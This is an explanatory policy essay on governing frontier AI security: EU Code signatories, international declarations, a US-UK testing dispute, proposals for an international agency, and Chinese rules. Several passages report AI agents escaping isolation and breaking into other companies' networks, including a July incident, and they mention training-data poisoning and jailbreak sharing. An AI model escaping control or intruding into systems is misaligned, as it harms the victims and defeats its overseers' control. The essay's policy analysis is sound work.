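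Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer was an initial signatory. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still applies to any model that Meta offers in the EU, whereas an industry body would have had no power over Meta after such a refusal.

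The process took less than a year, which is fast for a law but slow compared with the pace of AI development. It produced a usable list of security measures because experts wrote the text and companies could only challenge it. The Code still depends on a regulator with enough specialists to judge whether a developer's substitute for a listed measure is adequate.

### Rules that cross borders

A government can send inspectors to a data centre on its own territory. For a data centre abroad, it can usually only block the company from selling its product until the company provides evidence. The EU's market is large enough to make this a serious threat, but EU inspectors would still need permission to enter a data centre in Texas. The United States and China therefore matter most to any international security standard, and both have avoided the most demanding declarations.

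On 21 September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) listed the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Britain and France were not on the first list. The United States and China were missing, according to *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (The Hague Insider, 2026).

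The leaders asked companies to adopt safety procedures with mandatory testing before release. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members were to explore a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and call countries together when AI passes certain levels of capability. The statement does not define those levels or commit anyone to creating the institution.

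France hosted the next attempt on 9 November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), better known as the Paris Call, lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere. The day after the meeting, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

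Cohere signed in Paris two months after its chief executive had objected to the large American labs writing the rules. It joined two of those labs in promising to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight.

Developers that signed also promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That was a sensible addition after the July break-in. The signatories want to agree on how to classify incidents and to share warnings about serious ones, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. But the declaration doesn't address stolen weights or set common limits on risk. The French group CeSIA criticized it as too weak.

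The most widely signed declarations have required the least of governments. In early 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive AI in Paris that the United States and Britain refused to sign, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. The United States and China both signed the statement from a later summit in New Delhi. It had 86 signatory countries but contained no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*.

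The United Nations has the widest membership. In July 2026 it held its first meeting of all members devoted to AI governance, according to the EU's speech there (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). Secretary-General António Guterres called there for a global system of governance (Brookings, 2026). On 23 November he asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A year is a short time for 193 countries to reach an agreement, and Guterres cannot make any of them accept one.

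### The dispute over British testing

Even close allies can disagree about who should see a new model first. In April 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes signed the first formal partnership of its kind, promising joint exercises and shared test data, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The British institute, AISI, usually tested new models before their public release.

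On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. A senior American official said of the developers, "they're American companies," and added that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

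Neither government appears to have announced a settlement. But by 1 December, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards off, which almost certainly required OpenAI's cooperation. It is less clear whether the institute will again get models before their release.

The American position has some logic, since each additional tester gives thieves another target and the government may want to warn its own agencies first. But AISI built the network that the Astra models broke into, and few other testers could have built it. If American officials take 30 days and AISI then takes another 30, the company has to delay its release by two months or release before the British results arrive. The two institutes could avoid this by testing at the same time.

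The White House got what it wanted, at least for a while, by asking. Officials who can get results by asking may feel little need for a written rule, and companies have no clear way to appeal a request.

### Could an international agency check compliance?

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed starting with national rules and connecting them later. Developers would tell their governments about large training runs, security measures, data-centre use and test results. Over time, this reporting would develop into a system of approvals, inspections and minimum security levels. An International AI Agency would harmonise the national systems and check that they worked.

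Countries would have a reason to join, because a country without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Belfield thought this practical because so few companies can make the chips. Many steps in their production depend on one to three companies worldwide, while the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes each have 6 to 59 manufacturers.

The proposal relies on large training runs continuing to need huge numbers of advanced chips. Belfield accepts that it would be much weaker if developers found efficient ways to train without so many. It also requires the United States to offer chips to China in exchange for inspections, after years of restricting their sale. He expected the full system to take years or decades to build.

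International inspection would also create a security risk, because an inspector who studied how Anthropic guards its weights would learn what a foreign intelligence service wants to know. An international AI agency could avoid this by following the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits national aviation authorities and leaves them to inspect airlines. The agency could check whether the American regulator commissions strong simulated attacks and follows up the failures, without seeing the details of any lab's defences. This would work only if each government were strict with its own most valuable companies.

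### The position of Chinese developers

Chinese developers already work under binding rules. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to follow security requirements, and many services need an official assessment and registration. Much of this concerns political and illegal content, but the rules also cover training data and the security of the service. Under separate rules from November 2025, companies that run networks must report a significant cybersecurity incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one, which are shorter deadlines than any American state law for frontier AI sets.

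Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Official concern seems to have grown since. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

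The obstacles to sharing are still serious. A 2021 Chinese regulation requires makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. If OpenAI warned a Chinese developer about a flaw in software both companies used, the Chinese government might learn of it before anyone had repaired it. American companies have also accused Chinese ones of copying their models, and the strongest attackers on RAND's scale are states such as China.

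Chinese companies have reasons for suspicion too. The NSA decides which American models count as covered, and American officials ask to see new models before their allies do. In September, Trump described the AI race as one with no second place. Rugaber and colleagues report that, when asked about cooperation, he said he had not wanted to do anything with China because the United States was leading.

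Some exchanges could still benefit both sides. The most promising ones help the recipient protect itself without showing it how to attack the sender.

| What they might exchange | Benefit to both sides | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that an agent has escaped and may be attacking companies abroad | Each can tell an accident from a deliberate attack | Low, though the sender has to admit a failure |
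| Common definitions of incidents and their severity | They can understand each other's reports | Very low |
| The location of harmful text planted in public training data | Both can remove it before training | Low, if the warning leaves out how to use it |
| General methods for isolating agents | Fewer escapes anywhere | Moderate, because details could help someone get round the isolation |
| Working jailbreaks, or details of how a lab guards its weights | Some, for defence | High, because the same information helps an attacker |

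The July incident shows why notice of an escaped agent could matter so much. Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose model was responsible. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, officials in Beijing might well have suspected the American government. A warning about the text planted in DeepSeek's training data could have helped American developers as much as Chinese ones.

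When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the US and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also planned a November dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Wu's *China and the US agree* (2026) and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The published accounts don't explain which incidents would qualify or who would answer a call. A useful channel should let a government ask whether an attack came from the other country's labs, since the victim may know of the attack well before the developer does.

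Business leaders and scientists suggested similarly limited steps to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. These would not require either side to trust the other with its secrets, although a ban would be much harder to verify than to agree on.

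### The case for public rules

Someone has to decide how much risk of theft the public should bear to get better AI sooner. Unlike three companies, an elected government has a claim to make that decision, and voters can remove the government if they dislike the result. Courts can review a regulator's decisions, and before its rules take effect, a regulator normally has to publish them and consider objections.

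A government can require protection that companies would not choose on their own. In the earlier example of two labs, the public's losses could justify protection that cost each lab 300, but the labs would have no reason to agree to it. A law could require it of both, so neither would lose ground to a rival that refused.

Public rules apply even to companies that refuse voluntary standards. Meta, for example, refused to sign the EU Code, and a secretive start-up with no customers to reassure would never join a standards body. This matters a great deal if thieves choose the weakest lab, because voluntary standards leave out the companies most likely to need them.

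### The case against

A regulator can get the calculation wrong. The two-lab example assumes that a theft costs the public 1,000. If the true cost were 100, it would be worth spending at most 96 per lab, and a rule that made each lab spend 300 would waste most of the money. Nobody can measure this loss accurately before a theft happens. Companies know more about what each security measure costs, but they have an obvious reason to exaggerate it.

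Slow rule-making may be the more serious weakness. Amodei complained in June that the government's early actions were at least a year behind the technology. A rule that prescribes particular measures could be out of date before it takes effect. This is a good reason for laws to specify outcomes and leave the details to a body that can change them quickly. It does less to justify having no law, since companies have known for years that they should protect their weights.

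Politics can make a standard too strict or too lenient. An administration might approve a friend's model, delay a critic's, or abandon enforcement to try to win a race with China. Amodei's plan would limit the reasons for blocking a model, but a regulator can also favour a company by ignoring a failure. Fixed terms for the regulator's leaders, published reasons and judicial review would help. An industry body has different loyalties, so it might notice when the government is too lenient, but it would have little reason to complain.

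National rules can also conflict. Suppose a developer confirms on Monday 1 March 2027 that an agent has broken into another company, and the event meets every authority's definition of a serious incident. The developer must report it to New York by Thursday, the EU by Saturday and California by 16 March. If the developer also runs the affected network in China, it may have to report there on Monday afternoon. Each authority may require a different form, and the early reports will probably contain mistakes that later ones have to correct.

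A common definition and a shared first report would remove most of this duplication. Conflicting secrecy rules would be harder to reconcile. The EU might want to see a test result that the United States had classified, and the developer could not satisfy both.

### Letting industry draft and government approve

An industry body and a government can share the work of setting standards, as they do for cybersecurity in the American electricity industry. After a blackout in 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress made the industry's reliability standards compulsory. An industry-funded organisation, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), drafts them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can approve a draft, send it back, or order NERC to write a standard on a neglected subject, but it can't rewrite the text itself.

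Engineers who understand the grid write the detailed standards, and a public regulator decides whether those standards are good enough. NERC can impose large fines for violations, which an association without legal authority could not. Most Canadian provinces use the same standards under their own regulators, so one industry body can serve more than one government.

The weakness of this system is that it is slow. FERC approved the first compulsory cybersecurity standards in January 2008 but ordered a long list of improvements, and it did not approve the version that dealt with the last of them until November 2013. Nearly six years would be too long for frontier AI, so a similar system would need deadlines. If the industry body missed one, a simple government rule could take effect until the body produced something better. Companies that disliked the government's rule would then have a reason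 to finish their own.

Amodei offers another option, which he calls "regulatory markets", in which the government authorises and inspects private organisations that test models against its standards. Competing evaluators might find better methods than a single agency would, and they could pay specialists more. But if developers choose their evaluators, the most lenient ones will attract the most business. The government could prevent this by assigning evaluators itself and repeating some of their tests.

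OpenAI is also supporting work that a public system could use. It helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. The criteria will be open to anyone, but founders with money and staff can still shape them. A government that adopted them without careful review would be letting the companies set the standard.

Security standards divide naturally into how much protection a model needs and how to provide it. A government could decide that models above a certain capability must withstand attacks by criminal groups or by the most capable states, because that decision depends on how much the public could lose and on intelligence about attackers. Developers and independent engineers could then draft the security measures, and the government would approve them and commission simulated attacks to test them.

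A lab with data centres in several countries would still need approval from several governments. Those governments could reduce the burden by accepting one another's inspections, much as the Canadian provinces accept standards that NERC drafts. The EU could, for example, treat an American inspection as evidence that a developer meets the AI Act's security duties. This would first require an American regulator with the power to inspect, which CAISI does not have.
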